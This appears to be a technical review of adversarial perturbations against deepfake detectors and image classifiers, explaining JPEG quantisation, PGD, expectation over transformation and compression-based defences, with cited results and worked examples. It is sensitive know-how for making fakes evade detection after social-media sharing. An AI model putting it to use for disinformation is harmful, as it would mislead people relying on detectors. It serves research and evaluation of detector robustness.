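# Adversarial perturbations that survive compression and social-media re-encoding

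## Detectors, adversarial perturbations and what sharing does to a file

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. With deepfakes, the input is a fake image or video and the model is a detector meant to flag it. If the perturbation works, the detector outputs "real", but the image or video looks much the same to a person.

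Researchers often compute a perturbation and test it on the same unaltered file. But when someone shares an image online, the platform decodes it, often shrinks it, and compresses it again before anyone else downloads it. This re-encoding can change pixel values by about as much as the perturbation did, and many perturbations then stop working. Others keep working, some because researchers designed them to. Re-encoding also removes some of the faint traces that detectors use to recognise fakes, so it can help a detector by disabling a perturbation or hurt it by removing evidence. Fairly simple arithmetic in the JPEG format explains much of this.

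### What a detector outputs

A deepfake detector scores an image or video, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict of real or fake. The term covers detectors of both manipulated faces and wholly AI-generated images. In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) attacked the usual design for face video, in which a face tracker finds the face in each frame and the detector crops it, resizes it and scores it with a convolutional neural network (a network that slides small learned filters across the picture). They also attacked a detector that takes seven frames at a time, so it can use movement between frames as evidence.

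Detectors of generated images differ in how much they depend on fine detail. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors. One, Corvi, is a standard convolutional network with its first downsampling layer removed so that fine detail reaches the later layers. Another, UnivFD, adds a single trained layer to the general-purpose features of CLIP, a large pretrained vision model.

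Some detectors have no trained classifier. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) studied detectors that use an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses an image into a compact code and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder tends to reconstruct its own generator's images more accurately than photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. These detectors output only the error, without a threshold, and the range of errors varies between sets of images.

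### Computing a perturbation within a budget

Mavali and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ the perturbed one, f the detector and y the correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's output moves away from the correct label. The constraint keeps x′ close to x. Most work on detectors measures closeness by the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm), and ε, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 means no value may move by more than 8 levels. Mavali and colleagues used 8/255 for their main comparison, and Demchenko and colleagues tried every whole-number budget from 1/255 to 10/255.

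The perturbation budget is a convenient limit on how much an image can change, but it only roughly tracks whether a person would notice the change, so studies also report image-quality metrics.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to look for a solution. The reference for it is Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Each round applies one update:

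x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( x′ₜ + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L holds one number for every pixel value, positive if raising that value slightly would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. PGD uses only the sign, moving each pixel value by the same small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the edge of it, and the next round starts from there. A single step of size ε gives the fast gradient sign method, which is older and weaker.

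PGD may not find the worst perturbation the budget allows, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended at different perturbations, but their final losses were tightly clustered. From this they conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their images were handwritten digits and small photographs, not deepfakes, but PGD has become the usual attack for testing deepfake detectors too.

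All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which is possible in a white-box setting because they have the detector's parameters. In a black-box setting, they have neither parameters nor gradients, but they can estimate the gradient by querying the detector. Hussain and colleagues did this by sending it many slightly altered copies of a frame and measuring how its score changed. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model that they do have and hope that it transfers to the target.

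How well a perturbation transfers depends heavily on how similar the detectors are. In tests by Mavali and colleagues, PGD perturbations transferred well between two detectors that both use CLIP, but much less well from convolutional networks to CLIP-based detectors. Reconstruction-based detectors don't fit these categories well. Demchenko and colleagues point out that the component used to assess an image may be the same autoencoder that produced it. An attacker who ran an openly available generator already has a copy of that autoencoder.

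### What JPEG does to an image

*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes how Facebook processes uploaded images, drawing on earlier comparisons of uploaded and downloaded files. Facebook decodes the image to pixels and shrinks it if its resolution exceeds 2,048 pixels. It then applies an enhancement filter, whose exact workings outsiders have not determined, and compresses the result as a JPEG at a quality that varies from image to image.

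JPEG compression is the publicly documented part of what sharing does to a file. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) lists its steps in order: colour conversion, downsampling of the colour channels, division into blocks, the discrete cosine transform, quantisation and lossless compression.

Colour conversion replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one brightness value (luminance) and two colour values (chrominance). This step is reversible apart from small rounding errors. Chroma subsampling then reduces the resolution of the two colour channels, most often by half in each direction, because people see fine colour detail poorly. Each stored colour value then covers a two-by-two group of pixels. Subsampling alone therefore removes much of a perturbation that works by flipping colours from one pixel to the next.

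The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. ITU's *Information Technology* (1992), the text of the JPEG standard, fixes the first block at the top-left corner of the image and counts the rest from there. After subtracting 128, to centre the values on zero, the encoder applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block:

S(u,v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ s(i,j) · cos((2i+1)uπ/16) · cos((2j+1)vπ/16)

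The sum runs over all 64 values s(i,j) in the block. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other index. The result is 64 DCT coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. S(0,0) is the coefficient for the flat pattern and measures the block's average brightness. As u and v rise, the patterns become finer, ending in something close to a checkerboard. The transform itself loses no information, so an inverse transform recovers the block.

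JPEG loses most of its information in quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and stores the result rounded to the nearest whole number. The step sizes come from a table with 64 entries, one per pattern. The standard's example table for luminance has steps from 10 to 121, small for coarse patterns and mostly large for fine ones. Its designers derived it from experiments on what viewers can see. In the usual software convention, a quality factor of 50 uses this table as printed, higher factors shrink the steps and lower ones enlarge them. According to the ITU, halving every step in the table usually gives an image nearly indistinguishable from the source.

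Decoding reverses the encoding steps but cannot recover what the encoder rounded off. The decoder multiplies each stored whole number by its step, inverts the DCT, adds 128, clamps the results to the range 0 to 255, stretches the colour channels back to full size and converts to red, green and blue.

Rounding causes the attacker a second problem. Its output stays constant until the input crosses a halfway point and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and plain PGD can't use it to adjust the perturbation. Differentiable JPEG is a version of the codec that gets around this with a rounding step that passes a usable gradient.

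### What rounding does to a small shift

If a perturbation shifts one DCT coefficient by 12, the shift that remains after decoding depends on the quantization step and the coefficient's original value.

| Step | Original coefficient | Original, decoded | Perturbed coefficient | Perturbed, decoded | Shift after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 30 | 10 |
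| 40 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 40 | 40 |

With a step of 40 and a coefficient of 0, the encoder computes 12/40 = 0.3 and rounds it to 0, so the shift vanishes. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 20 becomes 32, which the encoder stores as 3 and the decoder restores as 30, so most of the shift survives. In the last row, rounding more than triples the shift. Without the shift, the coefficient of 12 would have rounded down to 0, but the shift raises it to 24, and 24/40 = 0.6 rounds up to 1 and decodes as 40.

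So quantisation can turn small changes into fewer, larger ones instead of removing them. If the original coefficients were evenly spread between multiples of 40, a shift of 12 would tip 30 per cent of them over a halfway point, changing each rounded value by 40, and leave the other 70 per cent of rounded values unchanged. The average shift would still be 12, but the pattern would suffer, because a carefully balanced set of small changes would become a few large jumps in places that the attacker did not choose.

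The perturbation is less likely to survive in real images than that suggests. In most blocks of a photograph, the coefficients of the fine patterns are close to zero, which is far from any halfway point when the step is large. The first row of the table is therefore the common case for fine patterns.

### Why a budget of 1 mostly disappears

The perturbation budget limits changes to pixel values, but quantisation acts on DCT coefficients. A budget of ε can move any one coefficient by at most 8ε. The DCT is linear, so the change in a coefficient depends only on the perturbation, not on the image. In the flat pattern, each of the 64 pixels has a weight of 1/8, so raising every pixel by ε moves the coefficient by 64 × 1/8 × ε = 8ε. In the other patterns, the weights vary in size and sign, and the coefficient moves most when each pixel changes by ε with the same sign as its weight. The absolute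 weights add up to between about 6.6 and 8, so the largest change is between about 6.6ε and 8ε.

This limit still holds after colour conversion. Luminance is a weighted average of red, green and blue, so it also changes by at most ε.

With ε at 1, no coefficient can move by more than 8. The standard luminance steps at quality 50 run from 10 to 121, and a coefficient at zero must move by at least half a step to round to a different value. In 53 of the 64 positions the step is larger than 16, so a shift of 8 leaves a zero coefficient at zero. The same holds for 43 positions even if every step is halved. A budget this small can change only the few coarsest patterns and any coefficients that were already near the halfway point between two rounded values.

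At ε = 8 the limit rises to 64 for the flat pattern and to about 53 for the least favourable one. That is enough to reach the halfway point in all but three of the 64 positions, which is the basic reason larger perturbations can survive compression that removes tiny ones.

A perturbation reaches the limit for one coefficient, however, only if every pixel in the block follows that coefficient's pattern. The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so if every pixel moves by ε, the squared shifts of the 64 coefficients add up to 64ε². Spread evenly, that is a shift of only ε per coefficient. A scattered perturbation with ε = 8 therefore moves a typical coefficient by about 8, no more than a concentrated one could move its single coefficient with ε = 1. At quality 50, rounding removes most of that shift wherever the image's own coefficients are near zero.

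How a perturbation is distributed across fine and coarse patterns therefore matters as much as how large it is, and ordinary PGD tends to distribute it badly. Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) argue in *MetaCloak-JPEG* that an optimiser with no gradient from the compression step concentrates its changes in the fine patterns, where the gradients on raw pixels and JPEG's quantisation steps are both largest. At quality 50, they found that about 56.5 per cent of the energy in the fine patterns survived, against 95 per cent or more in the coarse ones. Their experiments are a proof of concept on four images, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from the table of step sizes.

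### Resizing and cropping

Resizing damages a perturbation by averaging. Shrinking an image to half its width and height replaces each two-by-two group of pixels with roughly their mean. A perturbation that raised all four values by ε survives in full, but one that raised two by ε and lowered two by ε cancels out. When the signs are random, the typical remainder is half of ε. Smooth, broad perturbations therefore survive resizing better than speckled ones, as they do with JPEG compression.

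The face-video detectors that Hussain and colleagues attacked resize every face crop to fit the network's input, so a perturbation has to survive resizing even if nobody has shared the file.

Cropping leaves the remaining pixel values unchanged, but it can make the next JPEG save more damaging to a perturbation. If someone decodes a JPEG and saves it again uncropped, with the same table of quantization steps, the blocks fall in the same places, the coefficients already sit at multiples of their steps, and the second rounding changes very little. A perturbation that survived the first compression will usually survive this one. If someone cuts three columns of pixels from the left edge before saving, the new blocks straddle the old ones, the coefficients take new values between the multiples, and the perturbation goes through rounding all over again. *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection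 Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) treats these as separate forensic problems because the two kinds of double compression leave different traces.

Faint signals are sensitive to such a shift even when compression is as light as possible. In *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression*, Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues (2020) compressed images at quality 100, which leaves the block grid in place with almost no visible loss, and varied whether their crops lined up with the grid. Networks that identify a photograph's camera model scored above 0.88 in accuracy except when the training crops followed the grid and the test crops did not, where no network passed 0.71. Networks that detect generated images also lost accuracy in that combination, but networks that recognise ordinary objects were hardly affected.

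The experiment involved only the natural traces that forensic networks use, not adversarial perturbations. But a perturbation aimed at such a network is about as faint as those traces, and a shifted grid also changes how the encoder rounds it. The effect may differ between detectors. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026), cropping a perturbed image to the face before detection changed the perturbation's effect, and the change varied by detector.

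### Measuring whether a perturbation survived

The most direct measure is the attack success rate, the share of perturbed inputs for which the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. It means little unless we know whether it was measured before or after compression. Hussain and colleagues report an average of 99.05 per cent for their white-box attack on video saved as uncompressed frames. The same perturbations did not survive MJPEG, a video format that compresses each frame much as JPEG compresses a photograph. Liu and colleagues therefore aimed for perturbations that mislead a model both before and after the file is shared on a social network.

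Mavali and colleagues leave out attack success rate because it cannot separate a strong attack from a poor detector. If a detector already passes 30 per cent of fakes as real, an attack that does nothing would score 30 per cent. Re-encoding makes the problem worse, because compression alone can push a fake across the detector's threshold. A success rate measured after re-encoding should therefore be reported with the error rate on the same fakes, re-encoded the same way but without the perturbation.

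Mavali and colleagues instead rely mainly on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake image a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. It needs no threshold, so it is also the natural choice for the reconstruction-based detectors that output only an error value. An AUROC of 100 means every fake scores higher than every real image.

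AUROC scores of 50 and 0 are different kinds of failure. At 50, the detector ranks images no better than chance. At 0, it separates real from fake perfectly but in the wrong order, ranking every real image as more likely to be fake than any actual fake. An attack that drives AUROC to 0 still fully controls the scores. A defender could in principle reverse every verdict, but only if they knew that all the images carried the perturbation, because reversal would ruin the results on ordinary uploads.

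UnivFD's AUROC on untouched images was 91.4, averaged over three collections. Mavali and colleagues then perturbed both the real and the fake images, with a budget of 8/255, using the other three detectors together as surrogates, and the AUROC fell to 0.0. It rose to 51.5 after they shrank the perturbed images to 75 per cent of their size and compressed them at quality 50. The same processing on unperturbed images gave 89.5, so it did UnivFD little harm by itself. Re-encoding therefore removed the attacker's control of the ranking but left UnivFD close to chance. An average near 50 can also hide a mixture, with some images still on the wrong side and others recovered.

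AUROC also has a limitation, because real systems use thresholds and it does not measure accuracy at a specific one. With PGD perturbations from one surrogate and the same shrinking and compression, Corvi still had an AUROC of 67.5, clearly better than chance, but its accuracy at the fixed threshold was 50.0 per cent. A detector that gave every image the same label would get that score on an evenly split test set.

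## JPEG recompression against simple perturbations, 2016 to 2018

Researchers first tried compression as a defence on object classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories such as "washer" or "hamster". Earlier experiments had fed the perturbed image directly into the network. In the summer of 2016, two groups independently tested the effect of altering the perturbed image before it reached the network.

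### Perturbations on paper

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed perturbed images, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories). They measured survival with the destruction rate, which is the share of perturbed images that the classifier gets right again after a transformation such as printing and photographing. The rate counts only images that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong when perturbed.

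At a budget of 16/255, printing and photographing the images destroyed 12.5 per cent of the perturbations made in a single gradient step, with the fast gradient sign method. It destroyed 72.2 per cent of the iterative perturbations, which were made in many small steps towards the category to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. Each figure comes from about a hundred images at most, but the single-step perturbations also survived better in digital transformations of 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90 per cent of the iterative perturbations.

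The iterative attack towards the least likely category was the strongest on unaltered files but the weakest after the transformation. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many small steps fit a perturbation too closely to exact pixel values. One of their results supports this. When they kept only images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, the destruction rate for these perturbations rose to 87.5 per cent, so a confident error on the original file did not mean that the perturbation would last. They had not tried to make the perturbations survive, and they expected an attacker who modelled the camera to do better.

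### One gradient step and quality 75

The second group concentrated on JPEG. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested OverFeat, an older ImageNet classifier, on every image in the ImageNet validation set. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, cropped it to the central 221 by 221 square, added a one-step perturbation of size 1, 5 or 10 out of 255, and compressed the result at quality 75. At each stage they recorded the probability that OverFeat gave to its top label for the clean image.

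In one example, OverFeat labelled a clean picture of a lizard "agama" with probability 0.99. After a perturbation of size 1, it labelled the picture "rock crab" with probability 0.93. JPEG compression of the perturbed picture raised the probability of "agama" back to 0.96.

Few images recovered so neatly at the larger sizes, as the averages show.

| Perturbation size | Accuracy, perturbed | Accuracy after JPEG | Mean probability of original label, perturbed | Same, after JPEG |
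|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On clean images, OverFeat's accuracy was 58 per cent and the mean probability was about 0.6. A perturbation of size 1 cut that probability to below 0.15, and JPEG restored it to just over 0.4. JPEG raised the probability only slightly at size 5 and not at all at size 10. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that compression alone was far from a solution, since even their largest perturbations were barely visible to an untrained eye.

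This pattern is consistent with how JPEG rounds DCT coefficients. A scattered perturbation of size 1 shifts a typical coefficient by about 1, and at quality 75 a coefficient that starts at zero always rounds back to zero after a shift that small. A shift of 5 is enough to change a zero coefficient in 14 of the 64 positions, and a shift of 10 is enough in 25.

### The shuffled-noise control

If these perturbations depend on exact pixel values, any disturbance of the same size might work as well as JPEG. To test this, Dziugaite and colleagues took the change that compression made to each perturbed image, shuffled its values into random positions, and added the result to the perturbed image instead of compressing it. This "JPEG noise" has the same size and spread as the real change, but not the same arrangement.

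Adding random noise instead of compressing the images did not restore accuracy. At perturbation size 1, accuracy fell from 23 to 7 per cent with the noise, whereas JPEG compression had raised it to 48. The direction of the change therefore matters as well as its size. A colour image of 221 by 221 pixels has 146,523 values, and in that many dimensions a random change is almost certain to lie nearly at right angles to any given perturbation, so it adds noise without removing the perturbation. The change made by JPEG must partly oppose the perturbation. It is unclear how much of the further drop came from the noise itself, because the published results include no clean images with the same noise added.

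### The JPEG-subspace hypothesis

Dziugaite and colleagues proposed that a perturbation might work by pushing an image out of the region that natural images occupy. This region is a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements, and training does little to constrain a network's outputs outside it. Nobody can describe the region exactly, but ImageNet consists of JPEG files, so its images must lie within the larger set of images that JPEG can produce, which they called the JPEG subspace. If a perturbation is roughly at right angles to this subspace, compressing the image again would project the image back onto the subspace and remove the perturbation.

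Their results support this only in part. If compression were a good substitute for projection onto natural images, a perturbed image should recover to the level of a clean image compressed in the same way. It fell short of that level even with a perturbation of size 1. They wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG reverses small perturbations, and suggested examining the perturbations' DCT coefficients.

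"Subspace" is also an imprecise word for what JPEG produces. At a given quality factor, each stored coefficient is a multiple of its quantization step, so the possible images form a grid of separate points. Compression moves an image to a nearby grid point. With a small perturbation, this is usually the same point as before, while a larger perturbation leads to a different one. This could explain why perturbation size mattered so much without assuming anything about natural images. Scaling the validation images had also moved them off the grids of their original files, so compression was not simply returning them to their original grid points.

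Liu, Liu and colleagues later made the suggested measurement in *Feature Distillation* (2018) and found that one-step perturbations were spread almost randomly over all 64 DCT patterns. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, because perturbations at right angles to what JPEG keeps should sit mostly in the fine patterns, where the quantization steps are large.

Later work suggests that perturbations are not just fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that perturbations of ordinarily trained classifiers contain more fine detail than natural images, but that removing fine detail does not produce a robust model. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that the balance between fine and coarse detail depends heavily on the dataset.

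### When stronger compression starts to hurt

The OverFeat experiment used a single JPEG quality factor. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) varied it from 100 down to 20 on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) and German traffic signs (rescaled to 48 by 48). Stronger compression undid more of the attack at first, but past a certain point errors rose again, probably because compression artefacts confused the classifier.

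Das and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change needed to alter the classifier's prediction. On CIFAR-10, its success fell most steeply at quality 100, where quantisation does very little. They guessed that DeepFool had mostly changed the colour channels, which their encoder downsampled at every quality.

"Keeping the Bad Guys Out" (2017) retrained the classifier on compressed images to make strong compression less harmful, and called this "vaccination". Nine retrained models each voted on nine compressed versions of the image, for 81 votes in all. On CIFAR-10 images with one-step perturbations computed on the original model, that model was 28.97 per cent accurate and the ensemble was 79.57 per cent accurate. The original model's accuracy on clean images was 82.88 per cent.

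*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to ImageNet. Its system, Shield, compresses each 8 by 8 block at a quality factor drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict the rounding in any one block. Four classifiers then vote, each retrained on images compressed at one of those quality factors. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the 50,000 validation images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, like DeepFool, searches for a very small perturbation that fools the classifier. The attacks in the last two columns use a perturbation budget of 4/255.

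| Defence | Clean images | Carlini-Wagner | Iterative gradient sign | One-step gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 10.29 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.83 | 74.43 | 55.18 | 45.12 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.08 | 69.63 | 62.52 | 53.51 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 62.43 | 55.81 |
| Shield | 72.11 | 71.85 | 65.63 | 59.29 |

The best quality factor depends on the perturbation. Light compression removes the Carlini-Wagner perturbations, and stronger compression only lowers accuracy. Plain JPEG works best at quality 30 against the iterative attack, but is still improving at quality 20 against the one-step attack. As in the printing experiment, the one-step perturbations do less damage than the iterative ones on an unaltered file but survive better.

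Shield's row needs a correction. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019), written by a team that included several of Shield's authors, found that the original evaluation code also cropped each image to its centre. The attacks had not allowed for this crop, which accounted for a significant part of the reported robustness.

Other codecs gave less clear results. JPEG2000 replaces the DCT with a wavelet transform, which does not need to divide the image into small blocks. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) compressed images at each format's strongest setting. With one-step perturbations of size 5, Inception v3 correctly classified 63.4 per cent of images after JPEG2000 and 47.5 per cent after JPEG. But JPEG2000 had also compressed the images more,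 to about half the size of the JPEG files. At equal pixel-level error, neither codec was consistently better.

### Attackers who expect the compression

In all of these defence experiments, the attacker computed the perturbation as if the classifier would receive the file unaltered. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) gave the attacker the network's architecture and all its parameters, but no knowledge that the image would be transformed before classification. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attacker as one who designs the attack after the defender has fully specified the defence, and who uses knowledge of that defence.

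A defender cannot assume that an attacker is unaware of the compression. The JPEG standard is public, and anyone can upload a picture to a platform and download it again to see what changed. Guo and colleagues themselves criticised other defences by invoking Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) makes the same argument about learned codecs, which use neural networks to compress images, and calls it unrealistic to test such a defence only against attackers who ignore it.

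Guo and colleagues tested JPEG at quality 75 and four other transformations, using networks retrained on the transformed images. JPEG was a weak defence when they computed perturbations on the retrained network itself, even though they did not model the compression. They concluded that a strong transformation should be random and should block the attacker's gradient. Two of the other transformations, which rebuild the image from randomly chosen pixels or from patches of clean photographs, met both conditions.

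Athalye and colleagues showed that these two properties were not enough. They describe defences that leave the attacker without a useful gradient as relying on "obfuscated gradients". The classifier can still be just as easy to fool if the attacker finds the perturbation another way. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues used approximate or averaged gradients to defeat six of them completely and one partly. One of the six was the set of five transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed. JPEG failed, and accuracy under the strongest of the five transformations fell to zero at the smallest perturbation size in the original tests.

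Shield mentions this attack and an earlier one designed for JPEG, but says it is unclear whether the earlier one would work against random compression of each block. Cornelius and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 images at a budget of 16/255, without the accidental crop, and varied what the attacker knew. In each case the attacker tried to force one particular wrong label.

| What the attacker knows | Shield's accuracy | Images given the attacker's chosen label |
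|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| Network architecture only | 38.1% | 0% |
| Architecture and the compression defence | 21.4% | 0% |
| Architecture, defence and all parameters | 1.7% | 64.3% |

An attacker who knew about the compression but had to train surrogate models never got Shield to output the chosen label, but still cut its accuracy by two thirds. With 1,000 categories, a classifier can be wrong in many ways without giving the label the attacker chose. A deepfake detector has only two possible answers, so any error on a fake is the one the attacker wants, and the accuracy column is the better guide to a detector's risk.

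Very strong compression still gave some protection even against an adaptive attacker. In tests reported in *Feature Distillation*, Inception v3 classified none of the perturbed images correctly after JPEG compression at quality 75, but 34 per cent at quality 20 and 45 per cent at quality 10. However, compression at quality 10 also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 78 to 61 per cent, and a better attack could reduce its accuracy on perturbed images further.

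## Expectation over transformation and gradients through JPEG

The adaptive attacks that broke compression defences in 2018 depended on averaged and approximate gradients. Averaging gradients over many altered versions of an image lets an attacker optimise one perturbation for all of them. Attackers use approximate gradients for operations such as JPEG's rounding, which have no useful gradient. An attacker usually needs both techniques to make a perturbation that survives sharing.

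### Optimising for many versions of an image

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) because perturbations computed for one exact file often stopped working when a camera saw them from a new angle. In an ordinary targeted attack, the attacker looks for an image x′ that makes the classifier as confident as possible in a chosen wrong label, y*:

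maximise log P(y* | x′) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

EOT puts a transformation t between the image and the classifier, and averages over the transformations that might occur:

maximise E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] over x′, subject to E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

E is the average over transformations drawn from a distribution T, which the attacker chooses. T might contain random rotations and lighting changes for a picture that someone will photograph, or shrinking by a random amount, followed by JPEG compression at a random quality factor, for one that someone will share. Against a deepfake detector, y* is the label "real".

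EOT also changes the constraint, limiting the average of d, the distance between two images, after the transformation instead of before it. Athalye and colleagues needed this because they also perturbed the surface patterns of three-dimensional objects, which viewers see wrapped around the object rather than flat. They measured d in a colour space where equal distances look about equally different to people.

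People may see the original upload of a shared image as well as the compressed copy, so it still makes sense to limit changes to the uploaded file. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) keep the ordinary perturbation budget and take only the averaged objective from EOT.

Nobody can compute the average exactly when T contains endless possible transformations, so the attacker estimates its gradient from a sample of n:

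∇E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ log P(y* | tᵢ(x′))

In each round, the attacker draws n transformations, applies each one to the current image, computes the gradient with respect to the untransformed pixels, and averages the results. The attacker then moves the image one small step in the direction of the averaged gradient and draws new transformations for the next round. Averaging favors changes that help under most transformations, because changes that help under only one exact arrangement of pixels tend to cancel out.

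To do this, the attacker must differentiate through t. That is easy for rotation, resizing and brightness, because each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels plus a constant.

### Photographs and a printed turtle

Athalye and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, picked a random wrong label for each, and ran EOT against Inception v3. T contained random scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. They then tested each adversarial image under 1,000 new transformations drawn from the same distribution. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label 96.4 per cent of the time and the correct one 0.9 per cent of the time. It classified the original photographs correctly 70.0 per cent of the time under the same transformations.

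Three-dimensional objects were harder to perturb successfully. Across 200 combinations of a computer model and a wrong label, the average success rate in simulated views was 83.4 per cent, and some combinations did much worse. Athalye and colleagues then printed two of the perturbed objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each from different positions. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and recognised it in 2. It gave the baseball the intended label, "espresso", in 59. It recognised unperturbed prints of both objects every time.

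The two objects show that an attacker can succeed with a rough model of the real world, though they are too few to establish a success rate for physical objects in general. For example, the printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so Athalye and colleagues simply added random colour errors to T.

None of these distributions included compression, so the 96.4 per cent figure does not measure performance on shared files. The principle does extend to compression, and Hussain and colleagues later used EOT on face videos.

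### A toy example

Suppose an attacker adds a low-frequency change of size a and a high-frequency change of size b to a fake image. The detector is more sensitive to high-frequency changes, so its "fake" score falls by a + 3b. The image passes as real if the score falls by at least 3. Compression erases the high-frequency change and leaves the low-frequency change intact.

Without compression, the smallest change that works is b = 1, which lowers the score by exactly 3. That change has no effect after compression. To succeed with or without compression, the attacker needs a = 3, a change three times as large.

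Now suppose the attacker can make a + b at most 4, and the image is equally likely to arrive compressed or uncompressed. The obvious objective is the average fall in the score, which is (a + 3b)/2 + a/2, or a + 1.5b. A unit of b increases this average more than a unit of a, so the optimiser sets b to 4 and a to 0. The uncompressed score then falls by 12, four times what the attacker needed, and the compressed score doesn't change.

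The alternative is to stop counting any fall beyond 3.

| How the 4 units are spent | Fall, uncompressed | Fall, compressed | Plain average | Average, each fall capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 4 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| a = 3, b = 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| a = 4, b = 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

With the cap, putting everything into b gives only half the maximum, and every solution that reaches the maximum works both with and without compression.

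EOT's own objective behaves much like the capped one. The logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero, so once the detector is confident that one version of the image is real, raising that version's score further adds little. If the detector converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic curve, centred on the threshold, maximising the average log P(real) gives about a = 3.7 and b = 0.3, which succeeds both ways.

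But many attacks maximise the loss on the correct label instead, which here means −log P(fake). This loss has no upper limit and keeps growing as the detector becomes more certain that the image is real, and averaging it sends all 4 units back to b. The two objectives rise and fall together on a single unaltered file, so the choice between them hardly matters there. It matters when the attacker averages over versions that reward different changes.

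The better choice also depends on how often the attacker expects compression. If that probability is p, the plain average is a + 3(1 − p)b, so favoring a over b is better only when p is above two thirds.

### Why rounding blocks the gradient

JPEG's rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Software computes the gradient through the codec by multiplying the derivatives of its steps, so this zero makes the whole product zero, even though colour conversion, chroma subsampling and the DCT are weighted sums with usable gradients.

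Fardin and colleagues checked this at three quality factors. With standard JPEG, the gradient was exactly zero at every pixel. When they replaced only the derivative of the rounding step, the gradient was non-zero at every pixel.

A zero gradient can easily go unnoticed in EOT. If T mixes compressed and uncompressed copies, the compressed ones contribute nothing to the average gradient, and EOT becomes an ordinary attack on the uncompressed file. In the toy example, an optimiser with a capped objective would raise b to 1, reach a fall of 3 on the uncompressed copy and stop.

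### Substitutes for rounding

All the remedies replace rounding, or at least its derivative, with something smoother. Let x be a DCT coefficient divided by its quantisation step, and let [x] be x rounded to the nearest whole number. The coefficient of 12 with a step of 40 from the earlier rounding table gives x = 0.3, so [x] = 0.

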